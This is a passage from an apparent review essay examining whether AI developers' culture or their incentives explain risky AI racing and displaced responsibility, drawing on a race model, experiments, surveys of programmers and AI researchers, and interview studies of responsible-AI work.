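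An outside observer would see the same rushed release whether the cause was hostility, a large reward for speed or distrust of the rival.

### What the model assumes

The model represents enmity as a single number, e, without specifying its source. Patriotism could raise e, and so could fear of what the rival would do with the technology. Financial risk could also raise it, since a company that would go bankrupt if it lost has good reason to dread a rival's success, even if its staff like the rival's staff. Because culture and profit both enter through e, the model cannot separate their effects.

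The model also leaves out social responsibility. A team avoids disaster only because it would suffer as much as everyone else. Many harmful capabilities hurt others much more than the developer, as when criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. A company would probably take more risks with such an AI model than Armstrong and colleagues predict if it cared only about its own losses, and fewer if it cared about the hospital.

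In the model, the race also happens only once and has one winner, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Real companies release new AI models every few months and can watch each other between releases. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes one assumption by studying races that differ in how much a small lead matters.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the more basic idea that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country or company that speeds up may cause the contest it feared. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't capture this effect because its teams choose only once and so can't react to each other.

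The model also assumes that teams know the odds and calculate correctly. Its results follow from assumptions and draw on no data about anyone's behaviour, so they cannot show what e is for an engineer in San Francisco or Beijing, or whether that engineer thinks in these terms.

### A race between strangers

Experiments could fill this gap, but Deng and colleagues found hardly any on practitioners. Of the five experiments described here, one was on people building AI systems, one on software developers in general, and three on members of the public.

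*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the model, a game in which each participant played a company racing against one other company. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and not selected for experience with AI. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

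The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with how often players had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted they would be more careful at 90%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. They found no link between liking gambling and choosing Unsafe more often, though they had expected one.

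After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Players tended to copy each other. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

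The game shows that people will take risks against an anonymous stranger for a couple of pounds. Nationality made no significant difference, although the researchers could compare only South Africans and Poles with everyone else. Both findings make it more plausible that incentives can produce recklessness without any influence from culture.

But every player had a rival, so we don't know how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe. The researchers also didn't vary how players felt about their opponents. To test the effect of enmity, they would have had to vary those feelings while keeping the payoffs the same, for instance by telling some players that their opponent came from a friendly country and others that their opponent came from a hostile one. Finally, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game could not test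 how players treat danger to other people.

### Talk of a race, and what the public wants

If talk of a race makes people more willing to take risks, the race narrative could do damage whether or not it is true. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, included an experiment on this in a survey of 2,000 American adults. They first told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short articles. The first argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior security official. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

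The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27% reduction in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because participants had already absorbed its message or because the opening statement about an arms race had already influenced them. Every participant read that statement, so the experiment can't show how people react when they first hear about a race. The Hawking article also warned of war but had no clear effect, so something about Musk or the wording may have mattered more than the warning.

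Participants didn't treat competition and cooperation as opposites. Agreement with more military investment was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with agreement that America should work with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

More recent polls, which are not experiments, suggest the same mixture. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried, and RAND concluded that the worry came from broader views of China rather than fears about AI. Yet in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead. Americans can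 evidently dislike the idea of China winning without wanting to take more risks to prevent it. In the model's terms, their enmity may be above zero but below the point where the choice flips.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested the choice between safety and progress more rigorously. It used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an option to measure how much each one affects people's choices. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

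Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap roughly four times as large as the gaps on who should write the rules and where they should apply. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It was significant without the weights that make the sample resemble the population, so the weighted result is not good evidence that Chinese people don't share the preference.

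The American public leans towards safety about as strongly as the German public does, so if American developers care too little about safety, American culture at large is probably not the reason. The profession, the companies or the incentives are more likely sources.

Social class could also confound comparisons between AI developers and the general public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Most engineers at frontier labs would belong to this group, so a survey that found them less cautious than the public might be measuring attitudes common among well-paid professionals.

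The participants chose rules for other people to follow and gave up nothing themselves. The experiment is good evidence of what citizens want from governments, but weak evidence of what they would do as developers.

### Experiments on people who write software

Companies and professional bodies often respond to scandals by publishing ethical principles. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether one of the best-known codes affects developers' decisions. The code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people who work in computing. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, not specifically AI developers. They were all asked to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that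 the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

Participants then faced 11 dilemmas, many of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, they had to choose between downloading data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to download the data, as did six of the 56 who didn't see it. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals.

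With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the code. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of those who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who didn't, and even this gap was not statistically significant. The control group had also just read that their imaginary employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics and cannot show whether an ethical company culture matters.

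One result did stand out, from a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official emissions test. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them said they would write software to evade a test. The students who didn't mention it were more willing to do so (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from infamous cases than from principles. That is plausible, but students were not randomly assigned to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news might already have been more scrupulous.

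Volkswagen's engineers had raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. They knew the software was wrong, so a reminder of the principle would not have helped them much. Similarly, a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, cited by McNamara and colleagues, found that codes of ethics did little to discourage information systems employees from abusing computers, while a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. This gives some support to the critics' focus on displaced responsibility, though the study concerns employees' misuse of computers rather than decisions about a product.

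Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what people built, whereas all these dilemmas measured what people said they would do. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict strangers' scores on a maths test from biographical details of the kind found in job applications. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were experienced freelancers.

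The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first received data that represented some kinds of people badly, a common cause of biased predictions. The second received data without this flaw. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting the problem. Within each group, the researchers varied the rewards for good work.

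Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped directly, and it also led the engineers to work longer and respond more to rewards, which accounted for a third of the benefit. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias. But most of those given the guide didn't follow its advice, and as a group they did worse overall than those given only a reminder.

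The engineers' attitudes seemed to matter less. Those with less biased scores on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers did not write less biased code, and neither did women or members of ethnic minorities. These results are a reason not to assume that a team with better attitudes will build a safer product. However, Cowgill and colleagues did not measure the engineers' beliefs about their duties to society, which are different from unconscious associations.

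Of the five, this experiment best links people who build AI to something they made, and its results support data and working conditions over attitudes as an explanation. But most of these engineers were early in their careers, and the harm was one they could cause by accident. None had to decide whether to release a model they had learned was dangerous while a rival was about to release its own.

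## What surveys of developers and researchers show

Surveys have reached far more people who build software than experiments have, and some asked directly who is to blame when software does harm. Researchers collected most of the answers in 2024 or earlier, before any company had announced a model that could find thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. Those answers are therefore about much weaker systems.

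### Who developers hold responsible

Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) reports on a questionnaire that over 100,000 programmers filled in that January. According to Reichel's tabulation, about 69,000 of them answered a question about whether they had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of the code they write. Of these, 79.6% said yes, 14.3% were unsure and 6.1% said no.

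Another question was who is "ultimately most responsible" for code that accomplishes something unethical. ADTmag (2018) reported that 57.5% chose upper management. In Reichel's figures, 23% chose the person who came up with the idea and 20% the developer.

About four in five programmers felt obliged to think about ethics, but only one in five put the main blame on the programmer. This may not mean that they were displacing responsibility, because the question allowed only one answer. A programmer who thought she deserved 40% of the blame and her manager 60% would have had to choose the manager. Managers also usually decide what a company builds. Blaming them keeps the blame inside the company, whereas blaming users excuses everyone who works there. The survey didn't offer users as an answer, so we can't tell how many programmers would have blamed them.

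Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, two thirds through Prolific and the rest through online forums. About three quarters had experience of developing AI. The researchers asked 61 managers, from product managers to chief executives, who was responsible for making sure people followed ethical principles, and let them choose several answers. Of these managers, 64% chose the AI development team, 64% upper management, 43% the legal team and 43% the ethics committee.

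These managers did not simply pass responsibility down to the engineers or up to their own bosses. But the question was about who inside the company should enforce its principles, so again nobody could choose the user. One manager brought up users anyway, commenting that the team builds what the client requires and "we cannot control the end usage". Interviews are a better way to find out how common this view is, because people can name anyone they like.

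Neither survey supports the critics' strongest claim, that developers deny having any responsibility. A weaker claim, that developers accept less responsibility than people in other risky trades, could still be true, because nobody asked those people the same questions. If 57.5% of bridge engineers would also blame upper management, the programmers' answer reflects how employees see employers, not something particular to programmers.

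### What AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on bad users in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they sent a survey invitation to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started. Only 5.3% finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. People with a particular interest in AI's effects on society were probably more likely to reply. Also, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results reflect the research field more than the companies that release models.

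The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, came to 3.4%.

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see a familiar pattern in these answers, which all place the problem with users and treat the technology and its creators as neutral. This resembles the good-guys-bad-guys framing, but the categories don't match it very well. The team defined malicious use as intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, yet the answer they print as an example also blames armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations",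 so it hardly excuses the industry. Their example of misuse, which they defined as incorrect or inappropriate use, fits the framing closely because it describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Overuse doesn't fit, since a person who relies too heavily on a chatbot is not a bad guy.

The result also depends on which categories one adds together. The totals below are upper limits, because an answer could fall into more than one category.

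| Subject of the worry | Categories added together | Share of answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or improper use | Malicious use, misuse | 20.5% |
| The technology and the people behind it | Hype, performance, concentration of power, training data, "black box" models, profit motive | 21.1% |
| Very advanced AI | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment | 10.4% |

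In this grouping, worries about how people use AI are about as common as worries about the technology and its makers. The low figure for existential risk is also less striking, because a researcher who feared losing control of AI might have been counted in any of four categories. A "most worries" question also doesn't measure how likely people think an outcome is, so a researcher in San Francisco could tell Jasmine Sun that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still name something else as the main worry.

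More importantly, this question was only about worries, while the good-guys-bad-guys framing also includes a remedy. In the same survey, two thirds of researchers agreed that AI's creators should be accountable for what their systems do. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because technologists have often found it easy to shift responsibility onto users. A researcher can fear that criminals will misuse a model and still think the company that built it should answer for the harm. So the survey is good evidence that abuse is a common worry among AI researchers, but it gives little reason to think they use that worry to excuse developers.

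Only 0.2% of the answers, from about seven people, concerned international competition or conflict, and researchers were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare or education. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics* describes an older survey of 534 machine-learning researchers, who also tended to distrust military forces. These findings give no sign that the race with China preoccupies most people in the field, though they don't rule out a wish to win it, because someone who looked forward to winning would not list the contest as a worry.

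### Practitioners compared with the public

Critics often suspect that people who build AI care less about its dangers than the public does. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the same questions to a representative sample of Americans and to AI practitioners. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 516 members of the public and 140 practitioners. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values, such as safety, privacy and fairness, then rated the importance of particular values for AI systems that diagnosed patients, screened loan applicants, targeted advertisements or recommended films.

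Practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the public did. Adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, the gap was largest for accountability, at about a tenth of the rating scale, and about half that for safety. Among the public, 76% chose safety as one of their five values. Practitioners were less likely to choose it and more likely to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness.

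This gives the critics some support. It also helps test whether developers seem less cautious than the public only because they are well-paid professionals, a possibility that Lundgren and Tallberg's results raised. In Jakesch's survey, neither education nor familiarity with machine learning explained the gap, though the analysis did not allow for income. But people who were familiar with research on users rated most of the values as more important. Contact with users may make people care more about these values, or people who already care may choose that work.

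But the gaps are modest and the sample of practitioners is poor. Most answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. None of the four scenarios involved a model that could attack computer systems or act on its own. The survey is also dated, since it came out before ChatGPT.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey suggests that researchers differ from the public mainly in their optimism. In the survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Yet when choosing harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the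 public sample came from one, although the British researchers gave much the same answers as the others.

People can hold optimism of this kind and still recognise the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may knowingly accept a risk that others would refuse. This disagreement about how much risk is worth taking can lead to a hasty release without anyone displacing responsibility.

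One way to test whether industry culture changes attitudes is to compare researchers in companies with researchers in universities. More of the company researchers agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but the two groups otherwise gave similar answers. Company researchers were about as likely to think that AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on text or images (43%, against 47% in universities), and slightly more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% against 7%). O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference in their views on how AI affects different groups in society.

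This comparison holds the profession roughly constant while the employer changes. It suggests that working for a company makes only a modest difference to what AI researchers think. The result isn't conclusive, because everyone in the sample had published papers, and engineers who build products and never publish may be closer to their company's way of thinking.

### Employees and their bosses

Even if most employees are conscientious, their opinions may matter less than those of the people in charge. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area by smartphone in mid-2024. When asked how much the personal beliefs and values of the chief executive or founder influenced the company's products, 81% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers (79% and 74%), so the result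 probably doesn't just reflect disagreement with their bosses' politics.

Developers may exaggerate their bosses' influence, since doing so makes their own choices look less important. But the finding also gives a reason not to assume that the 57.5% in the Stack Overflow survey who blamed upper management were displacing responsibility, since they are right if chief executives do decide what products are like.

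Technology employees and their leaders differ politically. Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling (2023) compared American technology workers with employees in other industries. Selling explained in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* that only workers in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no other industry's employees were as hostile to established authority. Technology leaders were less conservative than leaders in other industries, but their employees were so far to the left that the gap between the two groups was the fourth largest of 18 sectors.

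Selling and Strimling concluded that this left-liberal outlook is characteristic of the profession rather than of technology firms, but could not tell how its members acquire their views. The outlook doesn't suggest much reluctance to accept social responsibility, since people with left-liberal values usually want companies to do more for society. European technology workers are also liberal, though Be’ery and Epstein (2025), in *The high-tech elite?*, found them neither completely distinct nor uniform in their values.

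In *Why AI is so alert to racism*, published by the Institute for Futures Studies, Selling argues that technology employees have unusual influence over products, citing ChatGPT's sensitivity to racism and sexism as an example. That may be right, but a company that wanted only to avoid bad publicity would have trained its chatbot the same way. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) find that the values of AI developers in particular differ significantly from the public's, and they describe the research on these developers as limited and often contradictory.

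The best evidence on founders comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, most of them millionaires, whose companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. For comparison, they also surveyed over 1,100 political donors and wealthy members of the public. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra dates the survey of entrepreneurs to February 2017.

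Founders were typically at least as liberal as Democratic donors on redistribution, trade and social issues, but they closely resembled Republican donors on regulation. American Affairs reported that 82% of founders thought it was too hard to fire workers. This combination of views was rare in every other group in the study.

A founder with these views can support paying taxes to help people harmed by technology while opposing rules on the technology itself. That is close to Friedman's position, and it gives a company little justification for holding back a product on its own initiative. But the questions founders answered about regulation covered matters such as labour unions and consumer protection, and a founder who wants to fire workers more easily may still favour safety tests for dangerous AI models.

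Broockman and colleagues concluded that founders' opposition to regulation comes partly from financial interest and partly from a favourable view of markets and entrepreneurs. One of their comparisons used a survey of undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students already shared many of the founders' views, although most had no company to protect, while biology students did not share them.

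This is the strongest survey evidence that values have an influence apart from money. It isn't conclusive, because a computer science student may already be thinking about a future start-up. The results also suggest that the industry both attracts people with these values and teaches the values to newcomers. A company that wanted a different culture might therefore need to hire different people as well as change its training.

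Employees seem less worried about regulation than the founders were. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 66.5% expected AI regulation to have at least a somewhat positive effect on technology in their field, and about 10% expected a negative one. The two surveys are seven years apart and covered different rules, so the difference in attitudes may be due as much to the rules covered as to whether respondents were employees or founders.

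### What people say they would do

Over half of the Bay Area developers Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and about 80% agreed that software developers face ethical issues in their work. The developers were then asked what they would do if they felt pressure to build something that could restrict people's freedom, such as a security feature that could be used for surveillance. In response, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone senior.

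Miklian and Hoelscher conclude that most developers comply with problematic orders, but their question was hypothetical. They say they also asked whether an employer had ever pressured respondents in this way, but they give no percentage for the answers, so we don't know how many of the 421 had been in this position or what they did. The example in the question is also ambiguous, because many ordinary security features, such as cameras and access logs, could be used for surveillance. A developer who agreed to build one might have thought the benefits outweighed the risks, or might have expected the company to add safeguards.

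The 26% figure is just as uncertain, because people who say in a survey that they would refuse an order don't face the risk of losing their job, as they might at work. The Stack Overflow survey shows that such promises are often conditional. Nearly 47% said that whether they would report an ethical problem in code depended on the problem, and nearly 36% would report one only within the company, according to ADTmag. About 13% said they would report it publicly.

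Developers' stated views of their own responsibility also change easily. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, recruited 263 programmers in the United States through Prolific and randomly gave each one of two texts. The first text claimed that leading experts see a programmer's job as mainly technical, so fairness is a matter for specialists, managers and governments. It added that fully autonomous systems will eventually be responsible for their own decisions. The second claimed that experts see the job as ethical too, and that programmers share the responsibility for preventing bias.

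Participants then rated statements such as "I feel a personal responsibility for reducing unfair bias in AI" from 1 to 7. Those who had read the first text averaged 4.80, and those who had read the second averaged 5.57. Their stated intention to correct bias also differed, at 4.72 and 5.36. Almost all of that difference came from people who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups. They averaged 3.71 after reading the first text and 5.02 after reading the second, while people who favoured equality averaged about 5.6 or 5.7 whichever text they read.

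The average score for sense of responsibility was 5.16, but every participant had just read a text meant to raise or lower their answer, so we can't infer from this average what American programmers normally think. There was no group without a text, so we can't tell whether the second text raised people's sense of responsibility or the first one lowered it. Both texts cited a consensus of experts, so some participants may just have agreed with the experts or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

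If the change was real, it is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to accept more responsibility. It also fits poorly with the idea of a deep-rooted culture, because an attitude that moves by three quarters of a point during a five-minute survey does not seem like one of Schein's unnoticed assumptions. But Román Almánzar and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not examine any code. When Cowgill and colleagues examined what engineers built, they found that a reminder about bias did little to reduce it.

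Reports about present behaviour have a similar weakness. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 68% of people with experience of developing AI said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work, but only about half of the managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for ethical compliance. Both claims may be true, since an audit takes more time and money than considering a principle. The claim about audits is more useful, because an outsider could ask to see the audit.

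Surveys can show how many developers believe that someone else is to blame, and whether that belief is more common among managers or staff, but not whether it is true, which depends on who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. They also can't show what a company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. A few executives decide that, with investors and competitors in mind. An engineer might honestly report a strong sense of responsibility and object to a release, and the company could release the model anyway. None of these surveys reports results separately for staff at frontier labs.

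## What interviews and workplace studies show

Most of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and hardly any ran experiments. This research therefore offers many explanations of why people build what they do, but few tests of those explanations.

### Awareness has grown faster than support

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Participants in later studies usually knew about these issues and could say why they mattered. The later studies may have recruited more thoughtful people. But Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too thought the field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, which a difference in recruitment can't explain.

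In early studies, teams tested a model for bias mainly after a public scandal or because one employee insisted. Since 2023, more practitioners have described set procedures, and some now have performance targets for the quality of their documentation.

Support for this work has not kept up, and more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give it a lower priority than other AI development. The teams doing it are short of staff and have to fit their tests into product teams' schedules. Some people avoid the work because other projects get more resources.

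These complaints don't sound like indifference, but many of the studies are based on interviews with people whose job is responsible AI, and staff in almost any support department would probably say they need more money and time. The review was also written by insiders. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind it covers.

A lack of skill can also look like indifference. Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other details. Those developers had accepted responsibility for the bias but did not know how to fix it.

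Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, found a similar gap among people who build products on models others trained. They interviewed 18 of these developers and surveyed another 86. The developers were well aware of dangers such as leaked data and misuse, but often did too little about them when planning a product or choosing a model. The main obstacle was a lack of clear policies and rules.

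### Dividing up the work

Developers can start to feel less responsible for harm as soon as a company divides up the work. Since the 1970s, programmers have built large systems from modules, parts that a person can use without knowing how they work inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about how this affects their sense of responsibility. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone outside their team should deal with it.

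Developers at different points in the AI supply chain placed at least some of the responsibility for harm on others. One engineer who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts, said that he was not fully responsible for its underlying framework, that the next engineer would know about bias, and that final responsibility lay with the client. A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality software to defence customers distrusted Facebook, which supplied the platform, and was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

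Some of this is reasonable, because a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment can't foresee every gun made from the pipes. But the translation engineer knew that translations could be biased and could have checked his own. If he didn't, and the next engineer assumes he did, nobody checks them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the same problem between companies. Poor records make it hard to trace a failure to its source, so each company can plausibly blame another.

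Modular design is mainly a practical way to organise work, since nobody can understand every line of a large system. Widder and Nafus argue that it is also a set of beliefs, in which a good engineer ignores whatever lies outside the module. To them, the translation engineer seemed to be stating facts rather than making excuses, as someone would if he held one of Schein's unnoticed assumptions. Engineers also found it harder to ignore harm when they stepped out of their professional role. When people asked one engineer whether his work helped drones to kill, he felt unable to say that it didn't.

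The division of labour can't be the whole explanation, because carmakers also assemble their products from many suppliers' parts, yet a company that makes brakes expects to answer for a crash if they fail. The difference may come from liability law and long experience of accidents, or from the professional culture of software. We can't tell which from interviews with AI engineers alone. If culture is the cause, it is probably the culture of the profession more than that of the United States, because Widder and Nafus recruited people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa and do not describe the habit as specific to any one continent.

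### The user at the end of the chain

In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, an early study based on interviews with only six people at five companies, developers assigned the main responsibility to users. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. They had still worked to prevent harm in other ways, for example by removing features that made a system unpredictable or by using a system only in confined spaces. One avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently. Researchers who ask only about ethics may therefore underestimate how much care developers take.

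The developers also thought users would gain little from technical details of how the systems worked. This is hard to reconcile with making those users responsible, because someone who doesn't know how a system reaches its suggestions will find it harder to notice a bad one. A doctor can compare a suggestion with medical knowledge, but the developer is better placed to know when the system tends to fail. If responsibility falls on whoever could have foreseen and prevented the harm, these developers were displacing at least some of theirs.

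The exception was a developer of healthcare software, who felt personally responsible for some users' wellbeing. Strict regulations also made certain precautions routine at the developer's company. This is some evidence that visible physical danger and firm rules can counteract the habit, though it comes from one person.

Law also shapes how far developers think their duties extend. In a 2020 study by Orr and Davis, summarised by Brown and colleagues, 21 practitioners in Australia cared more about whether their systems complied with the law than about wider ethical effects. Friedman would have approved of executives who did no more than the law required, but devotion to shareholders can't fully explain these practitioners' attitude, because they came from public bodies and universities as well as companies. People with limited time may well prefer to focus on the law because they can know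 when they have done enough to meet it, which is not true of a general duty to society.

### Launch dates and targets

An engineer who accepts responsibility for a problem still needs someone to agree to delay the product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Many described product teams as friendly. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sam, said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams would tell her they had no time before the launch.

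Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for ethical advice only after training a model, when any serious objection would mean a delay. People who joined a project at the design stage reported much better experiences, because the team could still change direction easily.

Performance targets create a similar problem. Companies steer their teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern, worked at a company whose revenue depended on keeping people engaged. To justify limiting a harmful activity, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. It would work especially badly for a new and dangerous capability, because there is no data on a disaster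 that hasn't happened yet.

Leaders' beliefs can shape everyone's incentives through the targets they set, even if most employees don't share those beliefs. These findings look more like an effect of organisation than of culture, since people who agreed with the ethics staff still ignored their advice. An interviewee called Dave thought that making ethics one of the company's headline numbers would have "changed everything". But an executive who admires speed will choose different numbers from one who fears accidents. Ali and colleagues connect the pressure to launch with corporate values such as Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action".

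Outside pressure can also override leaders' own beliefs. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI start-ups, found that founders adopted exaggerated marketing messages that conflicted with their scientific values. Widder and Nafus add that founders in effect had to hide their work on ethics from investors, who did not want them to admit their products' limitations. Culture, in the sense of what the founders thought was right, explains this behaviour poorly.

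Financial pressure sometimes makes companies more cautious. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said that his company had cancelled a customer's contract after news reports that the customer was using the company's software unethically. He thought bad publicity made owners act because it hurt profits. Other participants saw responsible AI as a way to win sales. A company with these motives will probably neglect harms that get less publicity than the ones it deals with.

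### Ethics as somebody else's job

Hiring ethics specialists can give other employees a reason to ignore ethics. Some product teams tried to hand all ethics work to the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed, even though the teams knew their own models better. Other teams had no contact with the specialists. A director called Siva said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, but academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

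Engineers with no specialist to rely on may still treat ethics as outside their job. One told Widder and Nafus that his normal week included no time for responsible AI and that nobody above him had asked him to worry about it. Elsewhere, a contractor wrote a team's first model card, a document that describes for other people what a model is for and where it fails. A temporary worker who did not build the model is badly placed to write one.

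AI ethics specialists usually can't stop a launch. Those Ali and colleagues interviewed relied on persuasion and personal contacts. One avoided words such as "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this work depends on, and one interviewee, James, had three bosses in a three-month internship.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd gave a more cultural explanation in a 2019 study of "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley companies. As Ali and colleagues summarise it, three beliefs hinder their work: technological solutionism (technology can fix social problems), meritocracy (the most able people rise and should decide) and market fundamentalism (the market should determine what a company does). Technological solutionism and market fundamentalism closely resemble what Barbrook and Cameron called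 the Californian ideology.

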